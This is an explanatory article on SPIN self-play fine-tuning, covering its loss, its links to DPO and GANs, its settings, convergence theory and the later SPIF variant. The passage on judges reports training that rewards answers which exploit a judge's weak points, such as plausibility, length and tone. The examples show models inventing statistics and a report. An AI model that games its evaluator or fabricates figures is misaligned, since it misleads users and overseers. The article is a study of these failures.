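# Self-play fine-tuning: training a language model against its own earlier answers

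## What is self-play fine-tuning, and which problem is it meant to solve?

Self-play fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model by training it on comparisons between good answers and its own answers. The model answers a set of prompts, training moves it toward the better answers and away from its own, and the improved model answers the prompts again for another round. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version, SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

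One example in the self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) paper concerns two addresses in Bonn. The prompt quotes directions telling visitors to sign in at Poppelsdorfer Allee 45 and mentioning a large lecture hall at Wegelerstr. 10, where the Mathematical Institute used to be. It then asks whether the two places are the same. The answer in the dataset is no. The 7-billion-parameter model zephyr-7b-sft-full answered yes, although it had already been trained on that dataset. SPIN uses the two answers to adjust the model so that the "no" answer becomes more probable relative to the "yes" answer. After one round, the model still answered yes and added that the institute had moved and changed its name, which nothing in the prompt supports. After a second round, it answered no.

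### The basic terms

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one ("learn" and "-ing", in an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The text that goes in is the prompt, x, and the text that comes out is the answer, y. Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

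p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities, so the formulas in this field use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

A language model first learns its probabilities in pre-training, by predicting the next token in a large collection of documents (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). The pre-trained model can continue a text but often responds poorly to a specific request. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers high probability. Instruction tuning is SFT that aims to make the model follow instructions and answer requests.

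The reference answer is the one in the dataset, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues describe their reference answers as human-annotated, but in their main experiment these answers came from a stronger model. Their dataset, Ultrachat200k, is a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues that OpenAI's models generated.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over possible answers, it is the sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)). Suppose the reference answers to a question are "no" nine times in ten and "yes" once, while the model gives each answer half the time. The divergence of the data from the model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero only when the model also answers "no" nine times in ten. (Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters.) Wang, Sun and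 colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that SFT is equivalent to minimising this divergence between the reference answers and the model. A model that minimised it perfectly would give each answer exactly as often as the dataset does.

Other training methods need preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date, while the rejected one recommends saying "you were busy". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard assumption is that the probability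 of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred, and if one answer leads by 2, its probability is about 0.88. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps that assumption but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. SPIN's loss closely resembles DPO's, but nobody has to label the pairs because the reference answer always counts as the better one.

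### Why not simply collect more data, or train longer?

Good training answers are expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, note that expert labour is limited and that the marginal cost of a large supervised dataset rises quickly. Preference labels add to the cost. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one trained by DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4, which was cheaper than hiring people but required access to a stronger model. Yang and colleagues also worry that once a model comes close to the level of its annotators, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it. SPIN addresses the cost but not this second problem, because it trains the model to match the reference answers, and Chen and colleagues concede that those answers limit how good the model can become.

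The cheaper alternative is to get more out of existing answers, but more SFT is a poor way to do it. Chen and colleagues trained zephyr-7b-sft-full for one more pass over Ultrachat200k and tested it on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. The average fell from 58.14 to 57.23. Most of the loss came from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects (60.92 to 57.89), and Arc, a set of reasoning questions (60.41 to 57.76), while two of the six scores rose. In a separate run that started from the underlying pretrained model, Mistral-7B, the second and third passes over the data improved the average by no more than 1%. A 0.9-point loss with one model and one dataset is thin evidence that repeated SFT does harm, but together the two runs are fair evidence that its gains level off.

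The plateau can happen while the model is still getting things wrong on prompts it has trained on, because the SFT loss has no term for the answers that the model gives instead. Another pass over the Bonn example would raise the probability of the "no" answer, and would lower that of the "yes" answer only because all the probabilities have to add up to one. Chen and colleagues observed that a gap in quality between the reference answers and the model's own persisted after SFT, and they used that gap as the training signal. Their loss moves the model away from its own answers, which take computing time to generate but don't require an annotator.

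### Games and self-training

The name "self-play" comes from games. Chen and colleagues trace the idea from Arthur Samuel's checkers program (1959) through TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 without records of human games. A program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so the opponent improves as the program does. In SPIN, the opponent is the model from the previous iteration, which generates answers, and the main player is the model now in training, which learns to tell those answers from the reference answers. When the iteration ends, the main player becomes the next opponent, and its answers should be harder to tell apart from the references than the previous opponent's.

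The other ancestor, self-training, comes from semi-supervised learning, where a small labelled set is combined with a much larger unlabelled one. The literature usually traces it to a 1965 paper by Scudder. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard procedure. A classifier trained on the labelled examples labels the unlabelled examples about which it is most confident. These are added to the training set as if their labels were true, and a new classifier is trained on the larger set. The process repeats until no examples are left or none qualifies. The selection is essential, because a classifier that labels everything at once and retrains on the result ends up where it began. But the confidence threshold is hard to set. A low threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that is itself based on few labelled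 examples. Mistakes can accumulate, as each new classifier learns from the errors of the last.

Self-training was common in language processing well before large language models. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) lists parsing and machine translation among the method's successes, but notes that little theory supported it. Later work proved that self-training can turn a weak classifier into a strong one in some simplified settings, but *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) still said it was poorly understood why a model gains from labels that may be wrong.

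Like self-training, SPIN repeatedly trains a model on its own output, but it treats that output as the rejected answer rather than the correct one. The correct answer comes from the dataset, so SPIN cannot use unlabelled prompts, which have no reference answer to compare with the model's own.

### What decides which answer is better

The analogy with games fails when a winner has to be chosen. The rules of Go determine the winner correctly even if both players are terrible, but no rule determines which of two replies to a professor is better. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes general text generation as a task without deterministic answers, which is why developers tend to train reward models for it instead of writing scoring rules by hand. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of self-play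 with language models and finds them concentrated in fields where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code.

SPIN also lacks the back-and-forth of a game. In each iteration, the opponent generates its answers before training starts, so they don't depend on what the main player does during that iteration. The main player "wins" by distinguishing those answers from the reference answers.

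A method that trains a model on its own answers needs a way to judge them, which can be a reference answer, the model's own judgment, or a checker outside the model. The literature often classifies methods differently. Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" to mean that the loop runs without continuing human supervision, so the term covers methods that use verifiers, reward models or even a teacher model. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) separates feedback that the model generates from feedback that comes from outside. This distinction is closer to what matters here, because the source of a judgment largely determines what can go wrong with it.

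An outside checker judges the model's answer by a test that does not depend on the model's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a final number matches. STaR, a method from 2022, keeps a chain of reasoning for training only if it ends in the correct answer (*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Much of the recent work called self-play is of this kind. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the common design, in which a "challenger" poses problems and a "solver" attempts them. The reward comes from a verifier or, failing that, from agreement among the solver's answers. Such tests are reliable for what they check, but bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number still passes, and most requests that people make of a chatbot have no test at all.

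Where no such test exists, the model can compare its own answers. It may score them directly, as self-rewarding models do, or answer the same question many times and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends the second approach for cases without labels or reliable verifiers. *G-Zero* (2026) even claims improvement in open-ended writing from internal feedback alone. The risk is that training rewards answers that look good to the judge but are wrong. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model that scores an answer without a reference measures how plausible it is, and self-play pushes the model toward answers that exploit this flaw. When the judge first had to commit to its own answer, its false-positive rate dropped from 0.719 to 0.012.

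Surface features mislead judges too. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons designed around length, formatting and tone. Without written criteria, the models picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, no better than guessing. With written criteria, they did so between 64% and 84% of the time. The comparisons were chosen to mislead judges, so these figures don't measure how often judges err in everyday use, but a model in training will tend to produce such cases if they earn reward.

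SPIN always treats the reference answer as better than the model's own, so there is no separate judge whose errors the model could exploit. But the reference is preferred even when it is mistaken or the model's answer was better. Training therefore rewards similarity to the reference, and a model can become more similar in manner without becoming more accurate. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is how economic growth in Horsham, a town in southern England, compares with that of its neighbours. The reference answer disclaims any access to the latest data and refers the reader to official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model began with a similar disclaimer, but then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gave projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the south-east of England. Neither the report nor the figures appear in the reference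 answer.

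## How does one iteration work?

SPIN starts from a dataset of prompts with reference answers and a model that has already been through SFT on that dataset. Chen and colleagues then run a short loop:

1. Sample one answer to every prompt from the current model, the opponent.
2. Pair each sampled answer with the reference answer to the same prompt.
3. Train a copy of the model, the main player, on a loss that falls as the reference answers gain probability relative to the sampled ones.
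4. Put the trained copy in the opponent's place and go back to the first step.

Training runs for a preset number of iterations, and the last main player is the finished model. Iterations are numbered from 0, and "iteration 0" refers to both the first cycle and the model it produces. The starting model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, generates the answers for iteration 0. The iteration 0 model generates the answers for iteration 1, and so on.

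One prompt in the paper asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer is that buses have historically been the most popular choice, with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. The starting model answered that 55% of commuters use cars, 23% use public transport, 12% use bikes and 10% walk. Chen and colleagues suspect that it made these figures up. After one iteration, the model opened with a disclaimer, gave no percentages and named the public transport network. Nothing in the training pair, which consists of the reference answer and the starting model's answer, labels the percentages as the mistake. The loss contains only the probabilities of the two complete answers, so anything the model learns about invented statistics must come from the contrast between answers across many pairs.

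Chen and colleagues' published code stores each pair as two short conversations with the same prompt, one named "real" and the other "generated". These names are the only labels in the data. Generation takes a long time, so the instructions recommend doing it in chunks of about 800 prompts in case of a crash.

### Where the loss comes from

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players with different tasks, and then show that one model can do both.

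Suppose first that the main player is a function f(x, y) that gives every answer a score, high if the answer looks like one from the dataset and low if it looks like the opponent's. The main player should make the gap between the two kinds of answer as wide as it can:

maximise the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y′)

Here y is the reference answer and y′ is the opponent's. The idea comes from integral probability metrics, which measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average score that any function in a chosen class can produce.

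The trouble with this objective is that it has no upper limit. Lowering the score of an opponent's answer from −10 to −20 earns as much as lowering it from 0 to −10, so training could push those scores toward minus infinity. The same flaw appears if the gap, m, goes into a linear loss, −m. Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss instead:

ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The logistic loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.313 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The slope also flattens, so a small increase in the gap lowers the loss by half that increase at 0, about a quarter of it at 1 and less than a hundredth of it at 5. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the main player can't yet tell apart. The loss never reaches zero, though, so the logistic form discourages runaway scores without capping them.

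The opponent has the opposite task, which is to write answers that the main player scores highly. Left to itself it would do best by always giving the single top-scoring answer to each prompt. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on moving far from the previous opponent, measured by KL divergence and multiplied by a constant, lambda (λ):

maximise the average of f(x, y) over answers y drawn from p, minus λ × KL(p ‖ p_old)

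Here p_old is the opponent that wrote this iteration's answers, and p is its replacement. This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(f(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise equals λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of p from the distribution on the right-hand side. Z(x) doesn't depend on p, so the quantity is largest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens when p equals that distribution.

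A large λ keeps the new opponent close to the old one. Suppose the old opponent answers the Bonn question "no" half the time and "yes" half the time, and the main player scores "no" at 0.05 and "yes" at −0.05. The new opponent then answers "no" 73% of the time if λ is 0.1, but only 50.5% of the time if λ is 5.

As it stands, the solution is of little practical use. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model, and there is no guarantee that a network could represent the resulting distribution. Chen and colleagues get around both problems by running the formula backwards. They take a language model, p_new, and ask which score would have made it the opponent's best choice:

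f(x, y) = λ × log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

This is the log-ratio reward. Solving for f also leaves a term, λ log Z(x), but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. (Zeng and colleagues use the same cancellation to derive DPO.) In the Bonn case, the log-ratio scores are 0.038 for "no" and −0.062 for "yes". They differ from the original scores, but the gap is still 0.1, and the main player's loss depends only on the gap.

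The last step is to restrict the main player to scores of this form. The main player is then a language model that scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since the previous iteration. Substituting that score into the opponent's formula cancels p_old and leaves p_new. The opponent's best reply to the main player is therefore the main player itself, which is why the fourth step of the loop can copy the weights. This is true of whatever weights training arrives at, though training may not find the best main player, since a real run makes only a couple of passes over the data.

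Putting the log-ratio scores into the logistic loss gives the loss that SPIN minimises, averaged over all pairs:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

m = λ × log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)) − λ × log(p_new(y′ | x) / p_old(y′ | x))

Training updates only p_new and keeps p_old frozen. The constant is called λ in the derivation and β in the paper's list of settings, the code, and Zeng and colleagues' account.

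### One pair in numbers

In this example, λ = 0.1 and we follow a single pair. At the start of the iteration, the main player is an exact copy of the opponent, so both give each answer the same probability. Both log-ratios are therefore 0, m is 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Every pair starts each iteration at this loss, however good the model's answer is, so a loss of 0.693 at the start of iteration 2 doesn't mean that the model didn't improve in the first two iterations.

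Now suppose training raises the log-probability of the reference answer by 1 and lowers that of the model's own answer by 9. The log-ratios are 1 and −9, and their difference is 10. Multiplying the difference by 0.1 gives m = 1, so the loss is 0.313.

In ordinary probabilities, the reference answer has become 2.7 times as likely and the model's own answer about 8,100 times less likely. The second change is so large because it is the product of small changes over many tokens. If the answer is 300 tokens long, a fall of 9 in its log-probability means the average token has become only about 3% less likely.

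The loss can also be read as a score for guessing which answer in the pair is the reference. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) turns the margin m into the probability that the main player assigns to the correct choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.73 once m reaches 1.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it would also be 0.313 if the log-ratio were −1 for the reference answer and −11 for the model's own answer. Reference answers can therefore become less probable during training even as the loss falls, a weakness that later versions of the loss are designed to remove. If the model reproduces the reference answer word for word, the two log-ratios cancel and the pair has no effect on training.

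With a larger λ, a smaller change in the model produces the same margin. At λ = 5, a difference of 0.2 between the log-ratios gives a margin of 1, whereas λ = 0.1 requires a difference of 10. The odds of the reference answer relative to the model's own answer must therefore rise by a factor of about 1.2, instead of about 22,000. This is how the KL penalty in the opponent's objective affects the main player's loss.

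### How it differs from direct preference optimization

DPO, as Zeng and colleagues write it, minimises

−log σ(β × log(p_new(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − β × log(p_new(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)))

where p_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model after SFT. Since −log σ(m) and log(1 + exp(−m)) are the same function, this is SPIN's loss with different names for the two answers and for the older model.

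DPO derives the formula from an assumption about how labellers choose between two answers, whereas SPIN derives it from a player trying to tell answers from two sources apart, with no labeller involved. SPIN matches DPO only when it uses the logistic loss, but Chen and colleagues' theory allows any convex loss that falls as the margin m grows, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m).

Zeng and colleagues describe SPIN as building a synthetic preference dataset and then running DPO on it. This describes a single iteration more accurately than Chen and colleagues' claim that SPIN and DPO are "fundamentally different". An engineer with working DPO code could run one iteration by labelling the reference answers "preferred" and the model's own answers "rejected".

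SPIN differs from DPO in where the pairs come from and what happens after training on them. Basic DPO trains once on a fixed set of comparisons, and the answers in that set need not resemble anything the model would write. The DPO model in Chen and colleagues' comparison was trained on data from UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each of 64,000 prompts, from a mix of open and proprietary models. In SPIN, the rejected answers are the model's own. Each iteration replaces them with new ones from the improved model and moves the older model in the denominator forward by one step.

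Zeng and colleagues take an example from an earlier comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning, and it suggests why fresh answers might matter. There are three possible answers, and the reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The dataset holds one comparison, in which A beats B. Any model that never gives B minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives A 10% of the time and C 90%, although the data contain no information about C. A single iteration of SPIN has the same problem because it uses the same formula. But if the model drifted to C, the next iteration would sample C, compare it with the reference answer and lower its probability.

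DPO can also be repeated, and Chen and colleagues mention an iterative version from 2023. But someone or something must rank the new answers each time. SPIN avoids this only because it assumes that the reference answer is better than the model's. The two methods can also be combined by running SPIN first and saving any preference data for a round of DPO afterward.

### How it differs from a generative adversarial network

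A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from 2014, also has one player that produces imitations and another that detects them. The two players are separate networks, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GANs influenced their method. Their objective for the main player resembles that of the relativistic GAN, and with a linear loss it reduces to the kind of objective that the Wasserstein GAN uses.

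In SPIN, the discriminator and the generator are the same language model at successive iterations, so no network serves only as a discriminator. Training still needs two sets of weights, because the loss includes probabilities under the frozen opponent, but it updates only one. Zeng and colleagues describe a method for text that is closer to a GAN, generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator with its own parameters trains against the language model. They also favour their own method, which learns a separate reward model from the same kind of pairs and then applies reinforcement learning. They expect it to generalise better than SPIN but to need more memory and more generation during training.

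Merging the two roles limits the discriminator. According to Chen and colleagues, GAN research often confines the discriminator to a particular class of functions so that it doesn't overpower the generator. SPIN's restriction is unusually tight, because the main player can change its score for an answer only by changing how likely it is to write that answer. Any progress at telling the answers apart therefore also changes how the model writes, though not necessarily for the better, whereas a GAN's discriminator can become very good at spotting fakes without the generator improving.

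### Settings and computing time

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from Ultrachat200k, using only the opening exchange of each dialogue. They ran four iterations, each with two epochs (passes over the data). From iteration 1 onward, they added the new self-generated answers to those from the previous iteration, which doubled the number of pairs. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. The times are for one machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

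| Iteration | Pairs | Peak learning rate | λ | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 1.45 h | 4.32 h |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 1.45 h | 8.64 h |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1e-7 | 0.1 | 1.45 h | 8.64 h |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1e-7 | 5.0 | 1.45 h | 8.64 h |

The remaining settings are ordinary for this kind of training. The optimiser is RMSProp without weight decay, the learning rate warms up over the first 10% of steps, and the maximum length is 2,048 tokens. With 64 pairs in each batch, iteration 0 takes about 1,560 updates and each later iteration takes about twice as many.

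Keeping the old answers departs from the algorithm as derived, in which every rejected answer comes from the current opponent. In iteration 1, half of the rejected answers come from the starting model, which is no longer the opponent. Keeping them may make training more stable, or it may use part of the training on mistakes the model no longer makes. Chen and colleagues varied the number of prompts and epochs in separate experiments, but they didn't test the effect of keeping old answers.

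In a test of whether new answers are necessary, training for more epochs on the answers from iteration 0 brought most of its improvement in the first two epochs and never reached the level of iteration 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found the same pattern with a later self-play method that uses a different loss, and attributed the plateau to rejected answers that stay the same while the model changes. That explanation fits the logistic loss, whose slope is close to zero once the main player can easily tell a fixed set of answers from the references, leaving little to learn from them.

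Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for iterations 2 and 3 because they were nearing the end of training, and they raised λ fiftyfold for iteration 3 because the model was close to convergence (see the last two rows of the table). Both adjustments make the model change less. The gains shrank toward zero by iteration 3, which they take as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. But with these settings, the last iteration would probably have changed the model only slightly anyway.

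Anyone repeating the experiment has to check the versions of the code, data and model. The instructions for Chen and colleagues' code give three epochs as the default, while the paper reports two. Scripts released in April 2024 are meant to reproduce the exact settings of each iteration. The datasets first uploaded with the code were wrong, and the group replaced them that month. The public copy of zephyr-7b-sft-full has also changed since the experiments, so to repeat them faithfully, researchers must either load the older version by its identifier or generate new answers with the current one.

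The four iterations take 5.8 hours of generation and 30.2 hours of training, or about 290 GPU-hours in total. Chen and colleagues describe generation as the main source of extra compute in SPIN and say that the training itself takes the same compute as SFT or DPO. This is a fair comparison for DPO, which uses the same loss, but it is harder to accept for SFT. SFT needs the probability of one answer under one model, while SPIN needs the probabilities of two answers under two models, although those under the frozen opponent could be computed once and stored.

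Wang and colleagues report lower times for SPACE. With the same number of prompts, two epochs and eight of the newer H100 processors, each iteration took 0.83 hours to generate answers and 3.20 hours to train. Five iterations therefore took about 20 hours, or 160 GPU-hours. These times are for SPACE, so they don't show how long SPIN would take on the newer hardware. Part of the saving comes from the recipe, because SPACE's training time stayed at 3.20 hours in every iteration, while SPIN's doubled after the first. SPACE also generated answers in batches of 256 prompts instead of 64.

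Training took about four-fifths of the time in both cases. Sampling more answers makes both generation and training take longer. When Wang and colleagues generated three answers for each reference, an iteration took 4.50 hours of generation and 6.80 hours of training. With seven answers, it took 6.20 and 12.23 hours, more than four times the total for a single answer. The extra answers helped in early iterations, but the advantage faded in later ones, and they went back to one answer per prompt.

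## What does the process converge to, and can the model surpass its reference answers?

In theory, SPIN stops changing the model once the model's answers to each prompt follow the same distribution as the reference answers. Chen and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of the method, in which each iteration finds the best possible main player and the loss averages over all possible reference and model answers. They write p_data for the distribution of the reference answers, so p_data(y | x) is the probability that the reference answer to prompt x is y.

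### Where the process stops

The first theorem rests on two assumptions. The loss must be convex, must never rise as the margin grows, and must slope downward at a margin of zero. A linear loss qualifies as well as the logistic one. The second assumption is that some setting of the model's weights reproduces p_data exactly. Two results follow:

1. If the opponent already matches p_data, no other model has a lower loss, whatever the value of λ.
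2. If the opponent doesn't match p_data, some other model has a lower loss, provided that λ is suitably chosen.

The first result follows from swapping the two answers in a pair. When the opponent matches p_data, both answers come from the same distribution, so either order is equally likely. A new model that gives some pairs a margin of 1 must therefore give equally many a margin of −1. The logistic losses at those margins are 0.313 and 1.313, which average 0.813, while an unchanged model has a loss of 0.693. Because the logistic loss is convex, every other nonzero margin also gives an average loss above 0.693.

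For the second result, Chen and colleagues compare a copy of the opponent with a model that matches p_data. As λ rises from zero, the matching model's loss falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences between the opponent and the data in both directions. That sum is positive whenever the distributions differ, so the matching model has the lower loss if λ is small enough.

The Bonn question from earlier shows why λ matters. Suppose the reference author would answer "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time, while the opponent gives each answer half the time. If the model stays the same as the opponent, its average loss is 0.693. Matching the author lowers the loss to 0.597 at λ = 1 but raises it to 0.770 at λ = 3. A small enough move toward the author's distribution would still lower the loss, and this holds for any positive λ if the model can represent all the distributions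 along the way. This supports Chen and colleagues' broader remark that training stops only when the two distributions match.

SFT has the same optimum, since its loss is also lowest when the model matches p_data. With perfect optimisation and unlimited data, SFT would therefore leave SPIN nothing to improve, so the theorem can't explain why SPIN improves a model that has already been through SFT. SPIN must help because real training is imperfect. Zeng and colleagues point out that the guarantees for SFT assume exact minimisation, which can't be achieved with a neural network, and they know of no study of how the remaining errors affect performance.

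One possible explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the direction that penalises a model for missing answers in the data. A model that can't match the data perfectly then tends to cover all of those answers and also give some probability to answers that aren't in the data. The reverse direction penalises those extra answers, but Zeng and colleagues note that minimising it requires answers generated by the model. SPIN generates such answers, and both directions appear in Chen and colleagues' proof. So it's plausible that SPIN corrects errors that SFT leaves behind, though nobody has proved that it works this way.

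### The exact update, and when it overshoots

A process that can rest in only one place may still never settle there. Chen and colleagues' second theorem makes it possible to check, because it gives the next model exactly when the loss is logistic:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × (p_data(y | x) / p_old(y | x))^(1/λ)

The sign ∝ means "equal after scaling so that the probabilities add up to one". The theorem assumes that the model can represent this distribution and that training finds the lowest possible loss. An answer becomes more probable if the old model gave it too rarely and less probable if it gave it too often, and λ controls how much the probability changes.

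In the Bonn example, the reference is "no" and the opponent's answer is "yes" in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of pairs. In the remaining half, the two answers are the same, so the pair has no effect. The margin m that minimises 0.4 × ℓ(m) + 0.1 × ℓ(−m) is log(0.4/0.1), or 1.386. The margin equals λ times the change in the log-odds, log(P("no")/P("yes")), so the exact update raises the log-odds by 1.386/λ.

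The log-odds start at 0 and the target is log(0.8/0.2), also 1.386. With λ = 1, the model reaches the target in one step. In general,

new log-odds = old log-odds + (target − old log-odds) / λ

so each iteration multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − 1/λ. The same rule applies to any two answers to a prompt, however many others there are.

| λ | Distance multiplied by | "No" after one iteration | "No" after two | In the long run |
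|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | below 10⁻⁴⁸ | swings ever further |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.500 | alternates forever |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | stays at the target |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | approaches the target |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | approaches slowly |

The distance shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be greater than 0.5. When λ is between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots, but by less each time. Chen and colleagues write that the process "naturally converges" to p_data, yet they used λ = 0.1 in three of their four iterations. With exact optimisation at that value, a model that gave "yes" too high a probability would next give almost all the probability to "no", and one iteration later almost all of it to "yes".

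These figures are calculated from the theorem, and nobody has observed a model swinging this way. Real training would not follow the formula, because it makes two passes over the data at a very small learning rate and stops before it reaches the exact minimum. At λ = 0.1, the Bonn model's loss would start at 0.693, equal 0.674 at the target and reach a minimum of 0.597, so training would pass the target after about a fifth of the possible fall in the loss. In practice, much of the limit on each step comes from the learning rate and the number of updates, rather than from λ as in the theory.

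The data also differ from those in the theorem. Each prompt in Chen and colleagues' dataset has a single reference answer, so the data don't show that the author would have said "yes" 20% of the time. For a single pair, the logistic loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. A model can learn something like p_data only if it generalises across similar prompts and training stops before it memorises the pairs.

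It is unclear how far past the target a real run goes. Chen and colleagues found that extra epochs in iteration 0 did not reduce benchmark scores, so any overshoot did no visible harm there. But when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN on other models in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, the size of the gradient, which drives the updates, fell from around 10⁴ to around 10⁻⁴. With a logistic loss, a gradient that small usually means the model already separates nearly all the training pairs by a wide margin.

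### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues place SPIN within imitation learning, an older family of methods from robotics in which a program learns from an expert's behaviour without seeing a reward. The program can copy the expert's actions directly, as SFT does with answers. Adversarial imitation learning, which includes the GAN-like method for text described earlier, trains the program against a reward player that looks for a score separating the expert's behaviour from the program's. SPIN fits this description, with the log-ratio as the score and the author of the reference answers as the expert.

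The loss and the limits on the reward determine which distance between the two distributions the game reduces. With a linear loss and rewards between −R and R, the distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the Bonn example it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The best reward player assigns R to answers the expert gives more often than the model and −R to those it gives less often, so the expert's answers earn 0.6R more on average than the model's. This equivalence requires the bound R, which linear SPIN lacks, so Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss.

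For the logistic loss, Li and colleagues start from Chen and colleagues' exact update and prove that, when λ is at least 1, each iteration reduces the KL divergence of the data from the model to at most 1 − 1/λ times its previous value. In the Bonn example with λ = 2, this guarantees that the divergence at least halves, and it actually falls from 0.193 to 0.044. The result doesn't apply at SPIN's usual setting of 0.1, where the divergence in the example rises from 0.193 to 2.27 after one exact step. SPIN can therefore be described as minimising KL divergence for some values of λ, but not for the value used in most published training runs.

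Li and colleagues also bound how far the game is from equilibrium after K iterations. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations. It assumes a linear loss, bounded rewards, and classes of models and rewards large enough to contain the correct ones. It also applies to the average of the models from all iterations, whereas developers keep only the last one, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For runs of three to six iterations, such a rate gives little information about the final model.

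The bound does grow with the square of the largest possible reward, and this led Li and colleagues to design a new loss, self-play imitation finetuning (SPIF). In SPIN, the ideal score for an answer is log(p_data/p_old), which has no lower limit if the expert almost never gives the answer. SPIF changes the game so that the ideal score becomes

(1/c) × (p_data − p_old) / (p_data + p_old)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Li and colleagues set c to 2. In the Bonn example, the ideal scores are then 0.115 for "no" and −0.214 for "yes", compared with 0.470 and −0.916 under SPIN.

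The resulting training loss is a form of least squares. It pulls the log-ratio reward of each reference answer toward 0.5 and that of each self-generated answer toward −0.5, and a third term penalises large changes in an answer's log-probability. Because each answer has its own target, this loss, unlike SPIN's, can't keep falling while both answers become less probable.

The third term greatly changes where the exact minimum lies. Li and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by only 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 would require the log-probability of a reference answer to rise by 500. With the third term included, the loss for a reference answer on its own is lowest at a rise of about 1. An exact SPIF step would then take the Bonn model from 50% to about 66% "no", close to what SPIN would do at λ = 2. Yet when Li and colleagues removed the term, their smallest model's average on four benchmarks fell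 only from 66.7 to 66.0. Such a small drop is good evidence that training ends well short of the minimum, and that theorems about exact minimisation are a rough guide to what these methods do.

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, which is also the source of Chen and colleagues' dataset. The table gives the average score on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The self-play methods ran for three iterations.

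| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
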